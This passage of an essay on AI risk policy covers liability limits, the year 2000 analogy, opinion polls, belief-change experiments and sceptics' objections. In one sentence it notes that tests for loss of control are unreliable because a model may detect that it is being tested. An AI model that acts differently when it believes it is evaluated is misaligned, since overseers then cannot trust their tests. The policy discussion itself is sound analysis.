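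### What a penalty can do

Lawsuits eventually made selling cigarettes expensive. The California report estimates that the 1998 settlement cost tobacco companies between $200 billion and $240 billion in its first 25 years. The litigation also revealed the companies' internal research, but only after smoking had damaged public health.

The same method could work for harm to users, where there is an identifiable victim, a company and often a record of the conversation. It is weaker against misuse, because the victim has to show that the model made a difference to the crime, and the developer can blame the criminal.

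Liability gives companies much too little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion, and society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the danger. But a company worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If everyone died, no court would be left to award damages. Compulsory insurance would put a price on the risk in advance, but insurers have no past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and they could not pay for the largest ones either.

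A penalty is more likely to work if it comes before the harm, as seat belt fines do. For example, a regulator could fine a company for skipping a required test. The EU can now fine developers who break its rules, but this power is too new to judge.

### A danger without a date

People writing about AI rarely compare its risks to the year 2000 problem, though the comparison seems natural because experts warned of a technical fault that ordinary people could not see. *Man and Machine* (2013) makes the comparison in a footnote, calling the problem "an important indication of the kind of risk advanced computing technologies entail".

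The analogy with the year 2000 fault holds for the gap in understanding between specialists and everyone else, but for little else. That fault had a known repair, a simple test and a fixed deadline. Loss of control over AI has no agreed repair, and tests for it are less reliable because a model may detect that it is being tested. It also has no fixed date. Forecasts of when AI might match people at most kinds of work differ by decades, so a government can accept the warning and still leave the problem to its successors.

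Some researchers do give a time frame. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. But a probability over ten years doesn't set a deadline. Companies have tried using thresholds instead, promising to act when a model reaches a certain level of ability. This can work without a forecast if the company doesn't move the threshold when a model gets close to it.

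### What people believe, and what they do about it

Many Americans are already concerned about AI, so lack of concern is not the main obstacle. In July 2023, 72% of American voters wanted slower AI development and 8% wanted it faster, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Straits Times reports that in September 2026, after the summer's incidents, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad. The questions differ too much to show a trend. In October, an Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep it under human control (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

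The extinction warning has persuaded fewer people than warnings about other dangers. In The Pulse of NH, 73% of Americans saw a "high risk" that AI would hack secure systems, 65% that many jobs would be lost and 33% that humans would go extinct.

People being polled give up almost nothing by supporting AI regulation. David Byler, a pollster quoted in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025), observed that someone with a normal job loses nothing if the government regulates AI. Under the decision rule, even a slight worry is therefore enough for them to say "yes". Their answers depend more on the wording when a pollster mentions a drawback. CBS News found that most people wanted AI development to slow down but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

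Experiments show that information about AI can change beliefs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies, with 10,800 participants in total, in which people were shown news headlines. In two of them, headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift at a talk at Harvard, where the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. These people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and the survey had no comparison group.

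Concern about AI does not always lead to action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. The statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on automation and AI, but about 3% did. Part of that gap may be due to the extra effort of following a link to another website at the end of the survey. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statement's effect on policy views had disappeared.

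The study, which is not peer-reviewed, was about job loss, a danger that many people can imagine happening to them. A message about extinction might do worse, if Trippenbach and colleagues are right. But none of these experiments tested lawmakers, who seem to have responded to seat belt warnings more than drivers did.

### If the danger is overstated

All of this treats a warning that changes policy as a success, but people who think the catastrophic risk is exaggerated may see such a warning as a mistake. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disagrees with them, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and a *Washington Post* article that called the risk "purely hypothetical". President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax. *Language Models* (2023) quotes the journalist Kevin Roose on other sceptics, who think that AI laboratories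 exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful.

*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) raises an economic objection, arguing that extreme or hasty rules have sometimes done harm and that the early internet grew under light regulation. The year 2000 problem is another reason for caution, because experts overestimated failures in embedded chips by a factor of thousands.

Much of the disagreement comes down to one number. A precaution is worth its cost if

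(chance of catastrophe) × (share of that chance removed) × (size of the loss) > (cost of the precaution).

Suppose a worldwide slowdown would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and that people would value avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers whose median estimate was 5% for outcomes such as human extinction. Someone who accepts that figure should support the slowdown, while someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 should oppose it. There are no past cases that could settle their disagreement.

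*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies that demands for more evidence can be a way to stall. It compares recent arguments against AI regulation with the "deny and delay" tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and objects that five of the 17 authors of one policy article had undisclosed ties to industry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, but acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect.

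The tobacco analogy is useful for disputes about particular laws and present harms, where companies may know more than they reveal, but it fits loss of control badly. Cigarette makers denied a danger that researchers had already measured in deaths, whereas the heads of several AI companies have publicly endorsed a warning about a danger nobody has observed. A critic's ties to industry are a reason to check their argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

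Some critics also fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this among the public, who remained more worried about present harms whichever headlines they read. Their study does not show whether officials, who have limited time and money, neglect one danger while working on another. Measures such as incident reports and better isolation of AI agents create the least conflict, because they would help against ordinary hacking even if catastrophe were impossible. A long pause creates the most, because most of its benefit would come from preventing a disaster that sceptics do not expect.
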